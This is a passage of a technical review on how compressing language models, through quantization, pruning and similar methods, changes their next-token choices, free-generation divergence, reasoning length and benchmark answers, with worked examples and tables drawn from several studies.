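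The design of the rounding grid also affects tokens the original model was confident about. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 1.2, a grid centered on zero must cover −1.2 to 1.2, which wastes part of its range. Its steps are 20 percent wider than those of a shifted grid that fits the weights exactly, so the variance of the rounding error is 44 percent higher. Helcig and colleagues compared the two designs on Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits. The centered grid flipped more tokens at every level of certainty, and the difference was largest, up to threefold, where the original was most confident.

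### How total variation relates to flips

Felicio measured flips and divergence together on a much larger scale, in 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The nine families of alteration included plain rounding at 3 to 8 bits, GPTQ, AWQ, three kinds of pruning, removal of whole layers, and random noise. The texts included solutions to mathematics problems, answers to multiple-choice questions, and Wikipedia articles.

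The flip rate was close to the mean total variation in nearly all the compressed copies. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and 95 percent of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A mean total variation of 0.05 therefore implies that roughly 5 percent of tokens flip. The ratio was about 1.00 on mathematics and 1.21 on Wikipedia articles.

The agreement looks surprising, since total variation was 3 percent and the flip rate 25 percent in the four-token example. But it appears only over many positions. With a margin density of 0.2 and an average shift of 0.25, Felicio's approximation gives a flip rate of 2.5 percent. Suppose that only two tokens compete at each position and that the density is the same at all margins. The same shift also moves a little probability at every position that does not flip. The amount is 0.25 times the slope of the two-way probability curve at that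 margin. Adding up the slopes over all margins, from zero upward, gives the total rise of the curve, which goes from ½ to 1:

mean total variation = 0.2 × 0.25 × ½ = 2.5%

In real text, however, small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio of flips to total variation, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that these effects mostly cancel, and predicted the ratio with a median error of 3.2 percent by adding random noise to the original's logits, without using flips or total variation measured from a compressed model. This suggests that the ratio depends mostly on the original's distributions, and that compression disturbs them much as random noise would.

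The ratio is an empirical regularity, but Felicio also proves a strict limit. Let the probability margin be the original's top probability minus its second. For the top token to change, the probability that the old leader loses and the probability that the new leader gains must together cover this margin. Neither can exceed the total variation, so a flip requires a total variation of at least half the margin. For any threshold h, this gives

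flip rate ≤ (share of positions with a probability margin below h) + 2 × (mean total variation) / h

The limit held at all 2.76 million flips that Felicio checked, but it is loose. If 5 percent of positions have a margin below 0.2 and the mean total variation is 0.03, the limit allows a flip rate of 35 percent, while the actual rate would usually be about 3 percent. The compressed models reached a median of 16 percent of the limit.

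### Why flips follow the square root of KL divergence

If every error in the logits doubles, the shifts in the gaps double, and so, roughly, do the flip rate and total variation. KL divergence quadruples. It is at its minimum, zero, when the two models agree, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so KL divergence grows with the square of a small error. The flip rate therefore grows with its square root:

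flip rate ≈ κ × √(KL divergence)

Here κ is a constant for one model on one kind of text. Felicio fitted the exponent to the data, and its average for each kind of text was between 0.48 and 0.53, close to the predicted ½. For a given model and text, all nine families of alteration were within 5.5 percent of the same curve on average.

The relation holds for KL divergences from 0.001 to about 0.25 nats, which covers most models at 4 bits and above. Above that range, the square root increasingly underestimates how many tokens flip. At 2 bits, KL divergence reached 8 to 18 nats and nearly every token flipped, so the relation no longer applied.

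An improvement in KL divergence therefore looks larger than the improvement in matching tokens. Felicio examined versions of Gemma 3 trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Their KL divergence was 29 to 57 percent of what ordinary 4-bit rounding produced, but they had 55 to 77 percent as many flips.

κ varied from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. Its median was 0.22 on mathematics solutions and 0.46 on Wikipedia articles, where the divergences covered a slightly wider range. At these medians, an average KL divergence of 0.04 corresponds to a flip rate of about 4 percent on mathematics and 9 percent on Wikipedia. Khan and colleagues found an average KL divergence of 0.0203 and a flip rate of 3.79 percent on the same collection of mathematics problems. This implies a κ of 0.27, which fits the mathematics median reasonably well.

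Most of the variation comes from taking the square root after averaging KL divergence over tokens. Suppose two texts both have an average KL divergence of 0.01. In one, every token has a divergence of 0.01, so the square roots average 0.1. In the other, a quarter of the tokens have a divergence of 0.04 and the rest have none, so the square roots average only 0.05 and the text will have about half as many flips. Mathematics resembles the second text, because most of its divergence comes from a few uncertain tokens. Total variation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to the error at each token, so it needs no square root.

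Felicio took pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent and checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. KL divergence misranked 0.2 percent of pairs when both models came from the same original and were tested on the same text. Across different models and texts, it misranked 10.8 percent, while total variation misranked 1.3 percent. KL divergence is therefore adequate for choosing between compressed versions of one model tested on the same text, but less reliable for comparing results from separate reports. The same problem would affect a comparison of two tokenizers, which always involves different models.

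### Predictions registered in advance

A pattern found by exploring data may not hold elsewhere, so Felicio ran two tests with predictions fixed beforehand. The first tested eight of the 19 models on a new kind of text, short Python programs.

| Prediction for Python programs | Models for which it held |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as KL divergence to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| The median ratio of flips to total variation is between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
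| The ratio of mean total variation to the mean square root of per-token KL divergence is between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| How evenly KL divergence is spread over tokens predicts κ to within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every family of alteration stays within 5.5% of a common KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The range allowed for total variation was wide, but the observed ratios were all between 0.98 and 1.05, which is stronger support than just falling within that range. The last prediction was stricter than Felicio's finding, which was about averages over models. Even so, the deviations on code were about three times as large as before. Pruning half the weights spread the KL divergence more evenly than other methods did, so KL divergence understated how many flips pruning caused.

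The second test used three new models and four kinds of text, along with released quantized models and software in practical use. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed within the earlier range for 37 of 38 compressed versions. On code, the ratio missed the predicted level for two of the three models, Mistral-Nemo and Granite, though Granite missed by a very small amount. Mistral-Nemo's median ratio was about 0.91, below the registered minimum of 0.99. When Felicio predicted the flips on one kind of text from the results on another, the median error was 10 to 16 percent with total variation and 34 to 53 percent with KL divergence. The test was inconclusive for 8-bit floating-point weights because the software produced invalid numbers in 10 of 12 runs.

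Total variation was also useful in speculative decoding, where a fast draft model proposes several tokens and the main model keeps those it agrees with. Felicio used total variation on a fixed text to predict how many of a draft's tokens the main model would accept. With greedy decoding in vLLM, a common program for serving models, these predictions were off by an average of 1.1 to 2.4 percent. Predictions from KL divergence were off by 2.5 to 5.1 percent on mathematics and about 18 to 22 percent on code.

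Very low flip rates are harder to interpret. The original model's top two logits are sometimes exactly equal because 16-bit numbers can take only certain values. These ties occurred at a median of 1.16 percent of positions in Felicio's texts, and a tiny numerical change can break them. Two programs running the same uncompressed model also disagreed at 0.20 percent of positions. That figure comes from only 1,024 positions, but it suggests that a flip rate of a few tenths of a percent may have little to do with compression.

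### What a flip count leaves out

Flips can be quite rare when a model is compressed to between 5 and 6 bits per weight. Helcig and colleagues gave different layers of Qwen3-8B different numbers of bits, averaging 5.70 per weight, to reach an expected acceptance rate of 99 percent. In their comparison on answers to 15 varied prompts, the compressed model and the original ranked different tokens first at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9 percent. A cookie recipe had one flip in 268 tokens, and an explanation of mRNA vaccines had 20 in 512. The overall flip rate is nearly twice what Felicio's ratio would suggest for a total variation of 1 percent, but they set the 99 percent target on different text, and 15 prompts are a small sample.

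The paper describes all 124 differences as minor changes of style, such as synonyms and punctuation, with no effect on the facts. That is hard to establish from a same-text comparison, because the test returns the compressed model to the original's text before it can finish its own sentence. In one answer, the original wrote "There are" where the compressed model preferred "Nodes are". Neither opening is wrong, but the test doesn't show how the compressed model would have continued.

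Helcig and colleagues also found that flips were about as common late in the answers as early, and concluded that quantization errors do not compound over longer sequences. The result suggests that errors in the model's stored internal states don't build up much over 512 tokens. But the test corrects every changed word before the next prediction, so it can't rule out that one changed word leads to more.

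A flip count also treats all changes as equal, whatever their effect on accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B. Both produced a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points. Wanda, which also factors in how strong each weight's input usually is, raised it by 4.8 points.

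KL divergence has the same limitation as a way to choose a build. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 69 public builds of two models. Across all builds of each model, higher KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the builds closest to the original, the ones most users would choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. In that group, KL divergence still tracked how many answers changed between right and wrong, but it was a poor guide to whether the changes were improvements.

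A same-text comparison also can't measure what happens after the two models' texts diverge. Deiseroth and colleagues give an example in which Llama-2-7B continues a passage about a church in Galveston, Texas. After the words "The church was", the original model wrote that it was built in the Gothic Revival style, while the LLM.int8() version wrote that it was originally located on 25th Street and moved in 1892. A same-text comparison would count a flip at "built" and then continue with the original model's text, so the claim about the move would never appear.

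## Free generation: how one changed token alters the rest of the answer

When a compressed model writes its own answer, nothing returns it to the original's text after a token flip. The new token becomes part of the input for every later prediction, so the two models continue different texts. Suppose the original writes "The soup was too hot" and adds that the cook let it cool, while the compressed model writes "The soup was too salty" and adds that the cook poured in some water. Adding the water need not be a compression error, because the original would probably have done the same after "salty".

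To separate rounding errors from the effects of the changed text, a tester has to run the original model on the compressed model's answer and check where the original would have produced a different token.

### How soon the answers diverge

With greedy decoding, the two texts are identical until the first flip, so a flip rate from a same-text comparison gives a rough estimate of when they will part. Suppose every token has the same chance f of a flip, whatever happened at the other tokens. The first token matches with probability 1 − f, the first two both match with probability (1 − f) × (1 − f), and so on:

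chance of no divergence after n tokens = (1 − f)^n

Half of all answers have diverged when this equals ½, at n = log(½) / log(1 − f), or roughly 0.69 / f. The table applies the formula to three flip rates from the same-text comparisons. The lowest is the disagreement Felicio found between two programs running the same uncompressed model. The middle rate comes from the 5.7-bit model Helcig and colleagues tested, and the highest from Chen and colleagues' 4-bit Qwen3-32B on web text.

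| Flip rate | Half of answers diverge by about | Still identical after 100 tokens | Still identical after 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | token 346 | 82% | 37% |
| 1.9% | token 36 | 15% | 0.007% |
| 10.7% | token 6 | 0.001% | practically none |

So even a good compressed model should rarely reproduce a long answer word for word. Half of all 1,000-token answers would match only if the flip rate were below 0.07 percent.

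The formula assumes that flips are spread evenly, but they aren't. If they cluster at the start of answers, the texts diverge sooner than it predicts, as in Khan and colleagues' test, where the median first divergence was at token 2. If flips cluster in certain answers, the others stay identical for longer. Suppose half of the answers have no flips and the other half have a flip rate of 3.8 percent. The average is still 1.9 percent, but 51 percent of answers are identical after 100 tokens instead of 15 percent.

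Du and colleagues tested TinyLlama with two 16-bit number formats and recorded where the answers diverged. Of 100 answers, 59 diverged, 33 of them within the first 51 tokens and 11 only after token 100. If all the answers had run to the limit of 256 tokens, a constant flip rate of 0.35 percent per token would have produced the same total, but with only about 16 divergences in the first 51 tokens. Some answers ended before the limit, which may explain part of the difference, but the early clustering resembles what Khan and colleagues found.

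The 10.7 percent in the table probably overstates how fast that model's own answers would diverge. It was measured on a fixed collection of web text, and a model tends to be more certain of text it generated itself by greedy decoding.

Since first divergences happen mostly at uncertain positions, a program can try to prevent them by using higher precision there. Khan and colleagues generated answers with a 4-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B and redid a step at 8 bits whenever the 4-bit model looked unsure. A rule based on the margin would have redone 14.7 percent of steps and caught 85 percent of the first divergences. In live generation, they tried a similar rule based on entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over tokens. With this rule, about 16 percent of steps were redone and the model solved 62.7 percent of 150 problems, compared with 64.0 percent at 8 bits throughout and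 55.3 percent at 4 bits. With so few problems, the result is not statistically distinguishable from the 8-bit or the 4-bit score.

### When the models sample

Two sampled answers usually differ even if the same model wrote both, so we need to measure how much of the disagreement compression makes unavoidable. For a single token, this is the total variation distance between the original and compressed models' next-token distributions.

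Let p(v) and q(v) be the probabilities that the original and the compressed model give to token v. However a program links the two random draws, both models can pick v at most min(p(v), q(v)) of the time, because neither can pick it more often than its own probability allows. Adding this up over the vocabulary gives

chance of agreement ≤ Σ min(p(v), q(v)) = 1 − total variation

A program can reach this limit by drawing one token for both models from the overlap between their distributions whenever possible, and otherwise drawing a separate token for each from what is left over. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 55 and 45 percent and the compressed model gives them 49 and 51 percent, the overlap is 49 + 45 = 94 percent, so the models' tokens must differ at least 6 percent of the time.

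Speculative decoding links its draws in this way, so under sampling, as Felicio notes, the main model accepts draft tokens at exactly this rate. The compounding formula also applies, with total variation replacing the flip rate. If total variation stays at 3 percent, even perfectly linked samplers would have diverged in half of all answers by about token 23.

Giving both models the same random seed is a weaker way of linking them. A simple sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the token where a random number lands. Suppose ten tokens each have a probability of 10 percent, and compression raises the first to 14 percent and lowers the last to 6 percent. The total variation is only 4 percent, but the longer first segment shifts all nine boundaries between tokens to the right by 0.04, so the same random number picks different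 tokens 36 percent of the time. Some programs add random noise to each token's score instead, which avoids this problem but can't guarantee agreement. After the first difference, the shared random numbers apply to different texts and no longer keep the answers matched.

Sampling settings can make a small probability change larger or smaller. Suppose compression shrinks the logit gap between two tokens by 0.25. The table shows how many percentage points the first token's probability falls at three temperatures.

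| Gap before and after compression | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 → −0.05 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 2.0 → 1.75 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

A low temperature amplifies the error when the top two tokens are nearly tied and dampens it when the first token has a clear lead. A high temperature halves the error when the two are nearly tied but has little effect when the lead is clear.

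Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

If compression only moves probability among tokens that the cut-off removes, the difference disappears. If a token crosses the cut-off, however, it enters or leaves the draw altogether, as in these three invented cases:

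| Cut-off | Original's probabilities (%) | Compressed model's probabilities (%) | Total variation before cut-off | Total variation after cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | 50, 26, 24 | 50, 24, 26 | 2% | 34% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 50, 41, 9 | 50, 39, 11 | 2% | 11% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 60, 34.1, 5.9 | 59, 34.9, 6.1 | 1% | 6% |

In the first case, the second and third tokens swap places, so each model can draw a token that the other excludes. Top-k with k = 1 is greedy decoding. Its cut-off falls between the top two tokens, so swapping them always changes the output.

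### Errors far smaller than quantization

Even without compression, two runs of the same model can diverge. Computers round the result of every floating-point addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first sum, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Graphics cards split long sums into parts in ways that depend on the hardware and the workload.

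Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how far this changes greedy output. Their paper, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, later appeared at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran each model in 12 setups, varying the type of graphics card (two types), the number of cards (two or four), and the batch size, which is the number of prompts processed together (three sizes). One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model trained on the output of a much larger one. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, over 90 percent of its answers diverged somewhere among the 12 runs with arithmetic in BF16, a common 16-bit format. With 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2 percent did.

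At one point where two runs diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, but 46.64 and 46.65 percent in the other. Divergence stayed below 3.4 percent when Yuan and colleagues kept the weights at 16 bits and did only the arithmetic at 32 bits, so storing the weights at 16 bits was not the problem.

The divergences also changed accuracy and answer length. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, or almost three problems. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long chains of reasoning, the standard deviations were 1.71 points and 211 tokens, though its answers also had a much lower length limit.

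Sampling made these differences harder to see. When Yuan and colleagues drew 16 answers to each AIME problem, the reasoning model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups. With 64 answers, the standard deviation was 0.4 points, compared with 0.7 points for 32-bit arithmetic, so ordinary sampling noise probably accounts for much of the remaining variation.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a simpler test on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace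 as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. Because this split separated only eight answers from the rest, most of the variety must have come from later splits.

The two studies disagree about why the output varies. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to parallel threads that finish in a varying order. Thinking Machines argues that the operations in a normal forward pass give identical results when repeated on identical input. In its account, the output varies because a server groups each request with a changing number of other users' requests, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different group sizes. When the researchers replaced the operations with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix increased the time a test server took to process 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

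This is strong evidence for Thinking Machines' explanation, at least in that setup. Du and colleagues' results also fit it, since repeated runs in one number format gave identical text when processing one prompt at a time. Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and hardware between runs, so their measurements are compatible with either explanation.

All these errors are much smaller than those from quantization. Rounding to BF16 changes a number by at most about 0.4 percent, whereas 4-bit rounding had a relative error of about 9.5 percent per weight matrix in Chen and colleagues' test. In TinyLlama, switching between the two 16-bit formats moved a typical logit by only 0.026. Yet 49 to 100 percent of greedy answers diverged in Du and colleagues' tests, depending on the model and task.

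A different text is therefore weak evidence that compression damaged the model. A fair test would also compare the original model with itself under the same changes of hardware and batch size, and attribute only the divergence beyond that baseline to compression.

### Longer and more repetitive reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so an early change can affect a lot of text. Quantization also tends to make their reasoning longer. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, using greedy decoding to rule out random sampling. They quantized two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion weights, by several methods and measured the average length of the reasoning on six benchmarks.

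At 4 bits, the chains were 4 to 43 percent longer than the original's, depending on the model and method. Plain rounding caused the two largest increases, and every other method stayed below 15 percent. At 3 bits, the chains were 19 to 292 percent longer. Accuracy did not always fall as the chains grew. With 3-bit GPTQ, the 30-billion-weight model's chains were 19 percent longer, but its accuracy averaged 74.7 percent, compared with 74.8 percent at full precision.

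Some of the extra text was repetition. Lian and colleagues split the chains into steps and counted a step as repeated if another step in the same chain had nearly the same meaning, according to a separate language model. On programming problems, most chains from the 3-bit GPTQ models had more steps than the original's and a larger share of repeated ones. Longer chains can also cancel out the speedup from compression. On one benchmark, the 4-bit version of the smaller model took 292 seconds and the original took 285, even though the compressed model produced each token faster.

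The changed tokens suggest how this happens. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* compared a 3-bit model with its original on the same text. The tokens with the highest KL divergence included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often begin a second look at a problem. Divergence at a position was strongly correlated with the original's uncertainty there (rank correlation 0.92). At uncertain positions, words of hesitation were also two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates, so a small error can easily make the model choose one of them. Once the model generates "Wait", the word becomes part of its input and affects what it writes next.

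In *RATIO* (2026), Bao, Yan and colleagues looked for the responsible tokens in two stages. First they ran the original and two 3-bit versions, made with GPTQ and AWQ, over the same mathematical reasoning text and kept the tokens that became more likely in both compressed versions. Then they let the compressed models write their own reasoning and ran the original over that text. This comparison separates rounding errors from the effects of a changed text. They kept the tokens that the compressed models still favored more than the original did. They decided borderline cases by looking at links to wrong answers and repetition, and read the surrounding text to exclude useful tokens. For the smallest model, this left 21 tokens, including "but", "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively".

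Finally, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the logit of each selected token during generation, with the size depending on how much quantization had raised that token. The table gives average accuracy and the average number of tokens before the final answer on five mathematics, science and code benchmarks.

| Model | Original | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit AWQ with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
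| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.1%, 10,100 | 33.8%, 29,700 | 30.9%, 38,000 | 40.7%, 18,500 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.3%, 7,200 | 55.7%, 16,600 | 62.5%, 11,500 | 63.6%, 10,000 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.2%, 6,600 | 62.4%, 13,900 | 65.7%, 9,400 | 67.5%, 7,300 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 68.2%, 7,200 | 53.7%, 10,700 | 57.3%, 7,700 | 57.4%, 7,300 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.5%, 5,900 | 72.7%, 6,400 | 74.6%, 6,800 | 74.5%, 5,900 |

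AWQ made the smallest model's chains almost four times as long and the largest model's 14 percent longer. The penalties removed about 70 percent of the extra length in the smallest model but restored only a third of the lost accuracy. A few words of hesitation seem to cause much of the extra length, but most of the lost accuracy must have other causes.

The effect of the penalties is better evidence than a correlation, because Bao and colleagues changed the tokens and observed the result. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* reports a similar experiment. Penalizing 50 hesitation words shortened the chains, making those words more likely lengthened the chains by up to 445 percent, and penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. But the penalties do more than undo the effect of compression. They also shortened the chains of full-precision models by 6 to 10 percent,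 and with GPTQ, *RATIO*'s penalties made the 14-billion-weight model's chains shorter than the original's.

Results can differ widely even when the compression is nominally the same. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with 3-bit GPTQ, Bao and colleagues measured 54.0 percent accuracy on MATH-500 and reasoning chains of 24,300 tokens. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* reports 71.6 percent and 6,800 tokens. The sample text that GPTQ uses for calibration may explain much of the gap. When Lian and colleagues switched a 3-bit model's calibration text from Wikipedia articles to mathematical reasoning, average accuracy rose from 28 to 65 percent and the average chain fell from 30,000 to 12,000 tokens.

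At 2 bits, many reasoning chains never finish. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion weights, using a limit of 32,000 tokens. Some chains began to loop before they produced an answer. Others reached an answer, then kept checking or restating it until they hit the limit. Across model-benchmark pairs, accuracy fell more where looping increased more (a correlation of −0.85). However, looping may be partly a symptom, since a model that can't solve a problem is more likely to go in circles.

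A short token limit can hide the problem by cutting the loops off. On a set of difficult science questions, raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens made the original 32-billion-weight model more accurate. The 2-bit version wrote much longer reasoning chains, but its accuracy stayed nearly the same.

Alimaskina and colleagues also used the feedback loop to repair the output. When a program detected that the model was repeating itself, it either accepted an answer from earlier in the chain of reasoning or handed the problem to the original model. This raised the 2-bit 8-billion-weight model's score on MATH-500 from 17.2 to 74.2 percent, though part of the gain came from problems the original model solved. In a separate test, the original wrote a short plan and the 2-bit model continued from it. The plan helped most where the 2-bit model was still partly usable but its chains had become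 unstable, and made little difference where the chains already ended normally.

### When different words lead to the same answer

Two texts can diverge early and still reach the same result. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical text in both 16-bit formats only 26.2 percent of the time. Yet the two programs either both passed or both failed the tests for 97.6 percent of the problems. The model solves about half of the problems, so the agreement doesn't come simply from failing everything. But some of the pairs that failed may have behaved quite differently from each other.

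TinyLlama's answers to mathematics problems agreed much less often. Its final number matched for 58 of 100 problems, including 41 where the whole text was identical. Of the 59 answers that diverged, only 17 reached the same number. Digits were eight times as common among the flipped tokens as elsewhere, whereas the larger reasoning models give most digits a probability close to 1. TinyLlama solved only about 2 percent of such problems in a separate test, so many of its numbers were probably guesses that changed when the text before them changed.

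Results from two other models in Du and colleagues' tests suggest the same explanation. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved about 27 percent of the mathematics problems, changing the number format made 19 of 100 answers switch between right and wrong. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved 66 percent, only 2 percent switched. A model that can reliably solve a problem can probably reach the right answer in several ways. But the two models also received their prompts in different formats, so ability may not be the only reason for the gap.

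A compressed model can also find the right answer and then abandon it. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* used another language model, whose judgments had been checked against human ones, to sort the errors of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500. The original made 72 errors, and in 19 of them it had reached the correct solution earlier in the chain. The 3-bit AWQ version made 265 errors and had reached the correct solution in 139 of them. The penalty on hesitation words reduced those 139 cases to 58.

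## Task and behaviour tests: when changed tokens change the result

A compressed model can word an answer differently and still get the question right, so counting changed tokens doesn't show how many results have changed. Task tests can show this by counting answer flips, which are questions the original gets right and the compressed model gets wrong, or the reverse. Average scores can hide these flips because gains and losses cancel out.

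### How equal scores hide different answers

Suppose the original model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The compressed model gets 50 of those 700 wrong, but it gets 50 of the other 300 right.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Both models score 70 percent, but 10 percent of the results have changed. The flip rate could be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent with the same scores, because two models that each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly may have as few as 400 correct answers in common.

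Nikolić and colleagues separate the number of flips from their direction. If f is the share of flips that are improvements, then

compressed score = original score + flip rate × (2f − 1)

In the example, f is ½, so the score stays the same. If only 40 of the 100 flips were improvements, the score would fall by 2 percentage points.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, first described answer flips in compressed language models. They tested Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights. Their six quantization schemes included GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits, and SmoothQuant, which rounds both the weights and the intermediate values to 8 bits. On the seven tasks in their main comparison, accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the original model's, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ caused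 almost no flips. Dropping layers and pruning weights also caused many flips before accuracy changed much.

Compression flipped more answers on harder tasks. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8 to 16 percent of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, but only 3 to 6 percent on easier questions about everyday physics. Larger models usually had fewer flips, though 3 to 8 percent of Llama-2-70B's answers still flipped at 4 bits. These figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the multiple-choice counts by about 20 to 40 percent.

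Gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because on a question with four options, a right answer can become wrong in three ways, while a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's gap averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. The 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones.

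Suppose the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Then 30 right answers become wrong, and about 53 wrong answers change. If a third of those 53 became right, the score would fall by 1.2 points. The share is usually higher because the remaining options are not equally likely. If half became right, the score would fall by only 0.4 points. The gaps therefore explain why accuracy falls so little, but they don't guarantee that the gains and losses cancel exactly.

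Newer results support the link between flips and the original model's uncertainty. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested quantized reward models, which score other models' answers, in 30 combinations of model and quantization method. Between 89 and 100 percent of the flips occurred where the original model's scores for the two answers differed by less than twice the typical quantization error. In a separate test on chat models acting as judges, 4-bit rounding changed 6.37 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions. Accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points, because 96 decisions became correct and 94 became incorrect.

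Dutta and colleagues also argue that flips are a sign of worse writing. They used GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 two-part questions on a ten-point scale. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 at full precision and between 6.80 and 7.02 with the three 4-bit schemes. When they read the answers, they found that one 4-bit version ignored an instruction to begin a story with a given sentence and treated π as an unknown variable. But one 4-bit scheme raised the 13-billion-weight model's grade from 6.52 to 6.81. The researchers attribute such gains to noise in the grading, which could also explain part of the losses.

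### How common answer flips are

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same cancellation on a much larger scale, using public question-level results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model with a task. The median flip rate was 12.0 percent, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 pairings the compressed model scored the same as the original, but 128 of those still contained flips.

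Flips have become less common. The median flip rate was 13.7 percent for models that volunteers quantized around 2023, and 4.8 percent for one company's quantized versions of Llama 3.1. The change in accuracy shrank by about the same factor, from 2.6 to 0.9 points. Neither group is a random sample, and the newer one includes much larger models, so better methods may not explain the whole improvement.

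Random flips would produce much of this cancellation. If each of 100 flips were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between gains and losses would have a standard deviation of 10 questions, or 1 percentage point on a 1,000-question test. A test of that size can't reliably distinguish a half-point decline from no decline.

Ranking two compressed models is even harder. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics problems, averaging over five samples of calibration text. GPTQ scored 74.28 percent and AWQ 73.70 percent, but GPTQ alone was right on 9.12 percent of the problems and AWQ alone on 8.54 percent. This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons. In five of the eight, using a different calibration sample could reverse the ranking.

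Even the original model's output can vary with the software and batch size, so compression does not cause every flip. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured this baseline variation on two decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. They gave each model the same 2,400 questions and counted how often its top choice changed.

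| What changed | 9 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Server restart, software, batch size or low-level code | 0 to 0.83% | 0 to 0.92% |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.88 to 2.12% | 1.04 to 1.62% |
| 4-bit quantization | 5.79% | 3.50 to 5.67% |

The 4-bit builds changed clearly more decisions than any other source of change. With 8 bits the difference was smaller, and in three of 32 comparisons it was not statistically clear. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, the 27-billion-weight model's Q4_K_M build got only six fewer right than the original, but 436 of its answers had changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right.

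Running the two models in different test setups can easily inflate the flip rate. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models at 8 to 2 bits and measured correctness agreement, the share of all questions that both the original and the compressed model get right. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC, a set of school science questions. The original model scored 81.1 percent. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies and the agreement.

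| Build | Accuracy | Both right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8 bits) | 64.2% | 62.0% | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| Q4_K (4 bits) | 64.5% | 61.9% | 19.2% | 2.6% |
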